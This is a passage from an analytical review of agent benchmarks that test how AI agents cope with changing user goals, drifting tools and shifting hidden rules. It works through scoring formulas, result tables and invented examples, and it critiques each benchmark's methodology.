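These operations describe only what the customer wants, not the earlier work that the agent has to correct. Withdrawing the price limit removes one item from the set, but the agent may keep offering flights from a shortlist it made under that limit. Switching back to Chicago restores the original set, but the agent has already given up the seat, and the price may have risen. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies a case similar to the last one, in which a simulated robot interrupts a route to do another task and must then resume the route from wherever that task left it.

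### AgentChangeBench and its four measures

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 tasks, with 165 in retail, 100 for an airline and 50 in banking. Each task lists the user's goals in order, such as authentication, transactions and dispute, and gives the user simulator one of five personas. In the airline tasks, these are a patient novice, a parent booking for a family, a hurried business traveller, a bargain hunter and a nervous first-time flyer. The simulator moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether the user needs anything else.

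Many of these shifts are therefore less disruptive than the move to Detroit. A customer who checks her transactions and then disputes one of them is making a second request, and the agent has nothing to undo. In Rana and colleagues' sample dialogue, the customer names both planned goals, unlocking her card and disputing a charge, in her first message.

The first measure, called the task success rate, is a weighted average of three shares:

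$$\text{success} = 0.25\,C+0.45\,A+0.30\,N$$

$C$ is the share of required facts that the agent passed on, $A$ the share of required actions it carried out, and $N$ the share of statements about good conduct that hold, such as that it verified the customer's identity first. The second measure, tool-use efficiency, combines the share of calls that ran successfully, $T$, with the share that had valid arguments, $P$:

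$$\text{efficiency} = 0.6\,T+0.4\,P$$

The third is redundancy:

$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{\text{redundant calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

A call is redundant if it repeats an identical one within three turns, or if it exceeds a limit of two calls to the same function in a batch. The fourth measure is recovery time. If the customer introduces the new goal at turn $\tau$, it consists of three waiting times:

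$$t_{\text{acknowledged}}-\tau,\qquad t_{\text{first relevant call}}-\tau,\qquad t_{\text{achieved}}-\tau$$

Here is an invented dialogue to apply them to:

| Turn | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for an afternoon flight to Chicago on 14 May |
| 2 | The agent looks up her booking |
| 3 | It searches for Chicago flights |
| 4 | She writes that the meeting has moved to Detroit |
| 5 | The agent repeats the Chicago search |
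| 6 | It says that it will look for Detroit flights instead |
| 7 | It searches for Detroit flights |
| 8 | It tries to book the cheapest one, which has just sold out |
| 9 | It books the next cheapest |

The shift came at turn 4, so the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. Five of the six tool calls ran successfully and all six had valid arguments, which gives an efficiency of 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1, or 90%. One of the six calls (17%) was redundant. If the agent also carried out every required action, passed on one of two required facts and met three of four conduct statements, its success score is 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.225, or 80%.

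Despite its name, this score isn't a success rate. Another agent might pass on every fact, meet every conduct statement and carry out two of the three required actions, but never book the Detroit flight. It would score 85%, more than the agent that booked the flight. The redundancy measure counts a repeated call as waste, even though repeating a call is a sensible check when a tool may have returned a shortened list.

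### What counted as recovery

Rana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all long since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. These figures come from their detailed tables and cover the newly written airline and retail tasks and all the banking tasks:

| Domain | Model | Success score | Shifts recovered | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
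| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 92.2% | 13.5% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9% | 79.2% | 24.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | – | 17.6% |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6% | 91.8% | 75.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3% | 79.3% | 61.5% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 58.5% | 71.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 57.7% | 58.7% |

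The abstract gives recovery rates on airline tasks of 92.2% for GPT-4o and 48.6% for Gemini, but the detailed table leaves Gemini's figure blank, and the researchers write that they ran out of credits for those simulations. The summary table lists 79.6% as Claude's success score on new retail tasks, but the detailed table lists that score for the old tasks. For four of the five personas, the recovery rate in the text differs from the one in the table.

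The definition of recovery is a bigger problem. A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, whether or not it achieves anything afterwards. In the detailed table, the recovery rate and the share of shifts that ended in a transfer add up to between 96% and 100% for these three models, in all 14 combinations that have figures. Almost every failure to recover was therefore a transfer, so the recovery rate mostly measures how often an agent didn't transfer the customer. A high transfer rate is not evidence that an agent is slow to detect shifts, which is how Rana and colleagues describe Gemini. A transfer can also be the right decision. In the sample dialogue, the customer asks about limits on wire transfers, and the agent, which has no tool for looking them up, passes her to a human.

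None of the result tables compares the same task with and without a goal change. The older tasks, adapted from tau2-bench, can't serve as a baseline because the researchers added goal sequences to them too. The results therefore don't show how much a goal change hurts performance.

### Newer models and stricter tests

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, require the agent to finish the job. They interrupted 165 web tasks with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail, usually after 60% of the actions the agent had needed for the original request. Their measure is the share of the $N$ tasks completed within $k$ actions of the interruption:

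$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the number of actions between the interruption and success in task $i$. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks and DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 49. Without the message, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. These agents clearly used the new information, but measuring what they lost by receiving it late would require a run with the final request from the start.

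Acknowledging a change is not enough if the agent doesn't act on it. In one example, a user comparing walking and driving times to a university adds that the trip starts at a place called Randyland. An unsuccessful agent may acknowledge this but leave the old address in the map's "From" field and report times for the wrong journey.

Zhang and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They took 125 tasks with known answers, in areas such as mathematics, programming and database queries, and gave each to the agent either directly or through a long conversation that ended in the same request. Along the way, the simulated user stated values that she later replaced and constraints that she later withdrew. These are the shares of tasks that earned full credit in September 2026:

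| Model | Direct request | Few changes | Many changes | Retention ratio, many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% | 0.30 |

Four other models did about as badly. Scores fell by 34 to 45 points with many changes, far more than the margins of error. The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. In a control, the user gave the whole request first and then only confirmed it for just as many turns. The average score there was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the direct request and 0.47 for the matching conversations with changes. But Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn constraint in the test only if obeying it would spoil the answer, so ordinary changes of mind would presumably lower scores less.

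An exact list of the current requirements didn't fully restore performance either. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.37 on conversations of medium difficulty and 0.55 when the researchers added the list at the end, still well below 0.78. The outdated messages apparently did harm even when the model also had a correct list. In a separate test with live tools, having the user restate the complete final request removed the measured loss of partial credit. A test in which the simulated user restates the full request at the end may therefore miss the problem altogether.

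The agents in the main experiment only had to give a final answer, so they had no earlier actions to reverse. Tack and colleagues' programming tasks are closer to the airline's problem, because an agent may have written code for a value that the user later replaces. In their conversations, the user revealed two details, made two revisions and switched tasks twice. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80%, or by three tasks, on 50 software repairs. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on the repairs. Tack and colleagues link such collapses to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching the code. They doubled the limit for two other models that often reached it, and both still solved over 70%, so the zeros may reflect the limit more than an inability to follow changes.

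### Software that outgrows its first design

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents extend code they wrote before they knew the new requirements. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the previous conversation or the tests.

In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files for patterns in the text. Later checkpoints require the program to support JavaScript and C++, then search by the structure of the code, then correct what it finds, and finally handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it when languages are added at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can mostly add to what it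 has.

Of 15 models, GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It passed all the tests for new features at 55 checkpoints (28.1%), but at 26 of those, almost half, it broke something from an earlier stage. No model completed a whole problem, which is less surprising given that Orlanski and colleagues had discarded problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt.

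They also measured how much of the code's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function $f$ has a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

$CC$, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a $CC$ above 10. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with two paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the other ten have a combined mass of 100, so the program's erosion is 200/300, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code, compared with 34% in 473 public repositories, and it rose during 77% of the agents' runs.

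An experiment with instructions counts against the natural reading of this result, that poor early design causes later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the model passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Two other models also wrote cleaner code without passing more checkpoints. Cleaner code may help only on problems with more than the three to eight stages used here, or the instructions may have distracted the agents. A more direct test would start some agents at a late checkpoint with well-designed code and compare them with agents that continue from their own code.

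*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, starts from real software instead of an empty folder. It groups the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, and each agent builds on its own earlier changes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%, while leading models score over 80% on isolated tasks. Agents added working features at a steady rate, but they broke old features faster than they repaired them, and the errors spread to later milestones that depended on the earlier work.

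*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of 48 release-sized tasks. However, Deng and colleagues point out that SWE-EVO resets the code before every task. Its tasks are large, with changes to 21 files on average, but no agent has to build on the code it wrote for earlier tasks.

### Scoring a moving goal

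When the goal changes, the grader needs a correct end state for every stage. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), one author writes the tests for each stage, and another independently writes a reference program from the same specification. Every new test must fail on the previous reference program and pass on the current one and all later ones. The first condition removes tests that check nothing new, but the second prevents later stages from withdrawing or replacing a tested requirement. SlopCodeBench has the same limitation because it carries all earlier tests forward. Both benchmarks therefore cover only the first row of the table of changes.

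Tack and colleagues take an existing task with a known answer, invent a history that leads up to it, and grade only the last turn. This saves them the work of grading every stage, but an agent that did nothing useful before the last turn could still get full marks.

Tests of changing goals can reward delay in other ways. Suppose one airline agent books the Chicago flight at once, while another asks for three confirmations first. If the meeting moves to Detroit in the meantime, only the first agent has a booking to cancel, so the second recovers sooner. As with asking a question, waiting is worthwhile only if its expected cost is lower than that of acting at once. If cancelling costs $40 and waiting costs $2, booking at once is better as long as fewer than 5% of customers change their minds during the delay. A test with a shift in every episode raises that share to 100%, so waiting looks better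 whenever cancelling costs more than the delay. Testers can correct for this by including episodes without a shift and by measuring time from the customer's first message as well as from the change.

The timing of a shift may also depend on the agent. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) criticizes existing tests for mostly fixing in advance when and how the user's goal will change, either on a schedule or in response to the agent's progress. Real customers often change their minds because of what the agent shows them, such as a much cheaper flight on another day. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with programming agents, includes a user who saw the finished work, reversed it and asked for a completely different approach. A script written beforehand can't easily reproduce that, because the user was reacting to what that particular agent had built.

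## Can agents keep up when tools and rules change unannounced?

Unlike noise, drift makes an agent's knowledge of its tools out of date. When the airline renames its date field, an agent that has made a thousand successful calls with the old name has good reason to keep using it. To keep up, the agent must detect the change, discard the old name and learn the new one.

### Detecting, discarding and relearning

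At first, a changed tool looks like a faulty one. Suppose random faults affect one call in ten, and there is a 1% chance that the system has changed since yesterday, in which case the old call always fails. After one failed call, the chance that the system has changed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. A second failure raises it to 50% and a third to 91%. So an agent should retry once or twice before it starts looking for a new field name. But if the system books a default date instead of returning an error, the agent will discover the change only if it checks the confirmation.

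An agent may also know that something has changed and still act on the old rule, because its record is full of cases where that rule worked. A tester can separate these problems by comparing four groups of agents. Suppose they have to learn an undocumented booking system by trying it out, with these invented success rates:

| Earlier experience | System | Told of a change? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
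| None | Old | – | 80% |
| None | New | – | 75% |
| Old system | New | Yes | 60% |
| Old system | New | No | 40% |

Agents score 20 points higher when warned of the change, and this difference measures how much they lose by failing to detect it. Even with the warning, experienced agents score 15 points lower than newcomers because they hold on to beliefs that newcomers never had. The two groups of newcomers differ by 5 points because the new system is harder, which is unrelated to adaptation. The number of tasks an agent needs before its success rate levels off shows how quickly it relearns.

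Some of what an agent learned before a change usually still applies, and this can hide some of the harm done by what is out of date. Tests also need episodes in which nothing changes, to expose agents that catch every change only because they always suspect one.

### Rewriting the tools

Many agents now access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard and supplies each tool's name, description, and the parameters it accepts.

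In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) began by studying how often real servers change. They tested 1,869 of them every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Servers also tended to gain tools and parameters, and their descriptions grew longer.

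Old versions often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated updates instead. They turned the patterns they had found into 11 "mutation operators", each a kind of edit:

| Level | Operators |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace one; remove one; add one and revise related descriptions |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters; change their constraints or types; remove some; add or remove some and revise the tool's description |
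| Description | Rewrite the tool's description; rewrite its parameters' descriptions; rewrite both |

In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one operator for a server and edited the server's code, under instructions to preserve what the server could do. DeepSeek-Chat wrote test cases to check the result. The benchmark, from July 2026, has 123 servers with 1,272 tools and 201 tasks. On average, a task gives the agent 26 tools and takes about four tool calls.

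DeepSeek-Chat also graded the agents, on a scale from 1 to 10 for how much of the task they completed. These are the scores of six of the 12 models:

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
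| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the 12 models scored lower after five rounds. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, but Claude Opus 4.6's drop of 0.38 is within the margin of error of about 0.4.

Liu and colleagues also rank the models by an "evolutionary competency score". For each task, they subtract the standard deviation of its three scores from their mean, then average the results over all tasks. This penalizes improvement as much as decline. An agent whose scores go from 8 to 7 to 6 gets a 6 for the task, the same as one whose scores go from 6 to 7 to 8.

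### A ticket search that missed trains

One task shows how a harmless edit can mislead an agent. The user wants a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either a city name or a station code, so the agent initially searched by city, found all the trains and got full marks. The tool's description was then edited to add that another tool could look up station codes. City names were still valid, but the agent now looked up codes first and searched only between two stations, VNP and SHH, and its score fell to 5.

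In a similar task, an edit added optional minimum and maximum prices to the ticket tool. GPT-5.4 set both to zero instead of leaving them out, found no trains and kept making faulty calls.

Neither mistake shows an agent clinging to old knowledge, because every episode in *MCPEvol-Bench* starts with the current descriptions and the agent has never used the earlier version. The agents therefore had no previously stable workflow for the updates to disrupt, although Liu and colleagues write that they did. In terms of the four groups above, they compared newcomers on the old system with newcomers on the new one, which doesn't measure whether agents detect a change or discard what they knew before it.

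The edited servers may be harder to use. Adding a tool lowered the score by an estimated 0.96 and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool or a parameter made little difference. An agent with more tools has more ways to make a mistake, as the search among 4,450 functions in *Hell or High Water* also suggested.

The choice of tasks could also explain part of the drop. Liu and colleagues generated the tasks from the original servers and kept only those that looked solvable with them. They also ran 86 tasks on both the current servers and 50 older, real versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, and the two Claude models also did worse on the older ones. Liu and colleagues read this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problems, but real updates go from older versions to current ones, and scores rose in that direction. Developers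 may have improved their tools, or agents may do best on whichever version the tasks were written for.

Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the edited servers from 6.24 to 6.71. Without the same comparison on the original servers, we can't tell whether memory helped it cope with updates or helped in general. A test of drift would have the agent work with the original server for a while, then move it to the edited one with its memory intact.

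### Rules that shift during the work

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules while the agent is working. In one of its 256 episodes, the agent plays a production planner who must decide what to do about each delayed order. The four options range from keeping the current sequence (the mildest) to moving the order to another production line (the strongest). Eight numbers describe each order, such as the remaining hours of labour and the recent trend in the line's output. A hidden rule combines three of these numbers into a score and ignores the other five. The higher the score, the stronger the best action.

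The rule belongs to one of four families. It may add the three numbers with different weights, use the weakest of three conditions, use the strongest, or check the conditions in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive one. The agent knows the four families but not which one applies or which numbers matter.

Each episode has 12 batches of eight decisions. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases, called probes, and see what each action would earn in each one. Nobody tells it what to look for or whether to probe. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new number replaces one of the three, and the effect of another of the three reverses. For the planner, a rising output trend calls for milder action before the change and stronger action after it.

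By default, the agent's record omits its past decisions but still shows how much they earned, along with the agent's own probes. The agent can therefore notice the change when its earnings fall or when it repeats an old probe and gets a different result. The feedback contains no noise, so a single different result proves that something has changed. An agent that repeated a few old probes before every batch could usually detect the change before it reduced earnings.

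The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one. With $\bar p$ for the agent's average payoff, scaled so that the worst action earns 0 and the best earns 1, and $\bar b$ for what random choices would earn on the same scale, it is

$$\text{CA}=\frac{\bar p-\bar b}{1-\bar b}$$

A random agent averages 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. Just before the change and at the end of the episode, the agent also states which numbers matter and in which direction. From these answers, Wang and colleagues compute how much of the change it identified, as an F1 score. These are the results for all eight models, from October 2026:

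| Model | CA, rule changes | CA, no change | Probes | Old probes repeated | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | – | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
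| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

The two weakest models' scores barely fell when the rule changed because they had learned almost nothing by then. The other six models' scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They partly recovered, but in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

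GPT-6 Sol's nearly equal scores with and without a change are weak evidence that it adapts well, though Wang and colleagues interpret them as excellent adaptation. The scores are hard to reconcile with the recovery figures. If Sol stayed at least 6.9 points below its earlier level for about half of each episode, it should have scored at least 3 points higher without a change than with one. The actual difference was 0.6 points, and chance may explain the discrepancy.

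### Did they explore again?

Most of the weaker models hardly ever repeated an old probe, so they had little chance of catching the change directly. In 36% of all episodes, the agent described exactly the same rule at the end as before the change. GPT-6 Luna did this in 66% of its episodes and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12%. Models that repeated more probes generally identified more of the change, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated the most and identified less than Gemini.

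Some agents detected a change but kept the old belief. In the planner episode, GPT-6 Sol noticed that a new number had become relevant. It also ran two probes that differed only in the output trend, and the payoffs showed that a rising trend now favoured stronger action, the opposite of the old rule. Sol then received an order with a steeply falling trend, chose the strongest action and got the lowest possible payoff for that order. At the end it still reported that a falling trend called for stronger action.

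Across all models, agents identified 33.5% of the numbers that had entered or left the rule, but only 10.8% of the reversals. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a reversal counts only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 74% of the replaced numbers. If it had independently got each direction right at the same rate, it would have identified 55% of the reversals. It identified only 28%, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

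Wang and colleagues then forced seven of the models to probe before every batch. On average, the number of probes rose from 43 to 63, but calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and did slightly worse. When the agents could instead keep their past decisions and the results, accuracy rose by an average of 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but are poor at choosing what to test. Both results fit that conclusion, but the researchers did not measure probe quality directly, and keeping past decisions also gave the agents more evidence.

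*AdaExploreBench* comes much closer to measuring the three steps than *MCPEvol-Bench* does, but it has no condition that tells the agent the rule has changed without saying how. If a warning alone restored most of the lost accuracy, the main problem would be detecting the change. If agents still reported the old directions, as Sol did, the main problem would be discarding the old rule.

### Neither rules nor goal

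The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests how well agents learn when they have no earlier belief to revise. The agent plays small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, using up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Its instructions say that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so an agent can't rely on having read about similar games.

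Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It therefore claims that humans can solve 100% of the environments, though this doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people who completed the same level on their first attempt. If the middle person among them needed $h$ actions and the agent needed $a$, the agent's score for the level is

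$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Only actions in the game count toward the score, not thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit, because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

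The square discourages blind trial and error, which makes sense for games with fixed rules. If the rules could change, it would also penalize sensible checks. Suppose an agent matches a human baseline of ten actions but spends five more checking that the rules from the last level still apply. Its score for the level drops from 100% to 44%. *AdaExploreBench* doesn't deduct anything for probes.

### One model, two scores

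When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its results on the foundation's standard harness and on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
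| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the score with the adapter was at least 35 points higher at every setting. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarizes the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped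 the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The adapter still added 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, when Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. This complicates the explanation, since keeping a usable record of past moves may matter more than keeping the reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra also did better with reasoning off than with a little reasoning. Perhaps it wrote more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which that harness carries forward.

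### Is the model adapting, or its scaffold?

The adapter supplies no strategy for the games and no hint of the rules. Astra has to discover both on either harness, and the adapter only affects how much of each discovery Astra keeps. Some other scaffolds contain all or part of the solution. In one experiment in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The people who built that harness had probably done much of the adapting beforehand.

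Memory alone isn't enough either. With retained reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played. The model also made a large difference on the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this the like-for-like comparison and criticizes the widely repeated comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which changes both the model and the harness.

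The model does the learning, but how much it can learn depends on a memory that the scaffold manages, so an adaptation score measures the two together. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness offers a fairer comparison between models, though it may penalize models trained to rely on retained reasoning. An airline that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the adapter score.

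The rules of these games never change, so neither score measures how Astra would cope with drift. A better memory could even make drift harder to handle, because it preserves outdated beliefs along with useful ones. In *AdaExploreBench*, access to past decisions helped six of the seven models tested but hurt Qwen3.8-27B. Its repeated probes fell from 5.5 per episode to 0.1, and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. To test whether the adapter keeps its advantage under drift, one could reverse the effect of one key halfway through an ARC-AGI-3 game and run Astra on both harnesses.

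## What happens when several disturbances act at once?

A customer may forget to give her travel date on a day when the agent's search tool is also faulty. Few tests cover such combinations. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbs four parts of an agent's work, but only one at a time, and leaves combined noise to future research. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with six disturbances of websites.

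Testing disturbances separately would be enough if the losses simply added up, but they may not. Suppose an airline agent has these invented success rates:

| | Search tool works | Search tool drops results |
|---|---|---|
| Date given | 80% | 70% |
| Date missing | 60% | 30% |

The faulty tool costs 10 points by itself and the missing date costs 20, so adding the losses predicts a success rate of 50% with both. The actual rate is 30%, because each disturbance blocks the agent's way around the other. With a working tool, the agent can often find the missing date in the customer's other bookings. With a known date, it can notice that the list of flights looks short and search again. The extra loss is called an interaction:

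$$I = p_{\text{noise}}+p_{\text{missing}}-p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{both}}$$

Here it is 70 + 60 − 80 − 30, or 20 points. Two disturbances can also lower the success rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. If both mainly make the hardest bookings fail, most of the bookings affected by the second would already have failed because of the first.

Multiplying the retention ratios is another reasonable way to predict the combined effect. It gives 80% × 0.875 × 0.75, or 52.5%, close to the 50% predicted by adding the drops. The two methods diverge for weaker agents. If an agent drops from 30% to 15% under one disturbance and to 10% under the other, adding predicts −5% for both together, while multiplying predicts 5%. Whether there is an interaction can therefore depend on which method the tester uses. The interaction estimate also includes the errors in all four success rates. With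 50 episodes in each cell, the 20-point interaction has a margin of error of 25 points.

Gupta crossed reworded instructions with tool faults, but his figures don't establish his claim that the dimensions of his test "interact in complex ways". Rewording lowered the success rate by about 9 points, and tool faults lowered it by 7.5 with one scaffold and 10 with the other. If these effects simply added, the combined loss would be 16 to 19 points, but he reports only 13. However, no whole number of successes out of 20, 40 or 80 gives his combined rate of 84.0%, and he has no table of the separate combinations.

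The StressWeb results suggest how disturbances might interact. On undisturbed websites, GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checkpoints that mark progress through a task. It passed 45.5% when 35% of actions failed at random, and 23.4% when some buttons needed a double click with no indication on the page. For both disturbances together, adding the losses in percentage points predicts 13%, and multiplying the proportions retained predicts 19%. The true figure could be lower than either, because random failures would make the double-click rule harder to discover. An agent that correctly tried a double click would often see it fail, and might conclude that the button didn't need one. GPT-5.2 would also have few steps left to try again, since it already used an average of 96 of its 100 permitted steps under the double-click rule alone.

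Measuring the effect of several disturbances at once requires testing them in combination, which can take many runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether agents hold out for a reward, varied whether agents could see each other's actions, two traits of their assigned characters, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. It tested all 64 combinations on eight models and collected 84,540 trajectories, or about 165 per model and combination. Testing seven disturbances that are each either on or off would require 128 combinations.

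### A grid game with everything switched on

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took the opposite approach in their grid game of February 2026 and switched on all their disturbances at once. The agent, which needs three key fragments to open the door, faces these complications beyond its five-by-five view:

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rule tile | Turns into something else when the agent uses INTERACT on it, by a rule the agent doesn't know |
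| Hidden cell | Has no fixed content until the agent uses MEASURE nearby |
| SCAN | Widens the window for one step |
| Observation noise | Misreads up to a fifth of the cells |
| Slips | Make up to a tenth of moves fail, and more when energy is low |
| Hazards | Cost points on contact and can spread to neighbouring cells |
| Regime shift, every 25 steps | Changes how reliable actions are and how much energy they use |
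| Teleport, every 50 steps | Moves the agent to a landmark |
| Drift, every 100 steps | Makes the agent's own moves less reliable or its sensing more expensive |

INTERACT, MEASURE and SCAN all use energy, and the hidden rule also depends on energy. If the agent's energy is high, a rule tile becomes a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty. An agent that scans a lot to cope with misread cells may therefore have too little energy to get a fragment from a rule tile.

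Here is an invented sequence of play that follows these rules. The agent already has two fragments.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Move east, where the window shows a fragment | The cell is empty, because the window had misread it |
| 23 | Move north | The agent slips and stays where it is |
| 24 | Move north | The move succeeds |
| 25 | SCAN | A rule tile appears three cells north, beside a hazard; the log reports a regime shift |
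| 26–27 | Move north twice | The agent now faces the rule tile |
| 28 | INTERACT | The tile becomes a hazard |

Rule tiles may always do this, the regime shift may have changed the rule, or the agent's low energy may be responsible. Low energy is the right explanation, but the agent can't determine that from this one result. If nothing else had changed, the agent would have had fewer explanations to rule out. The log does show that the environment has shifted, though not how, so the agent doesn't have to detect the shift itself.

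Disturbances may also interact because of when they are scheduled. If misreading cells slows an agent down, it is more likely to still be playing at step 50, when a teleport can undo its progress. A faster agent may finish before the teleport.

### What fifty games can show

These are the success rates over 50 games per model and grid size, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
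|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35–61) | 40% (28–54) | 26% (16–40) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (22–48) | 22% (13–35) | 30% (19–44) |
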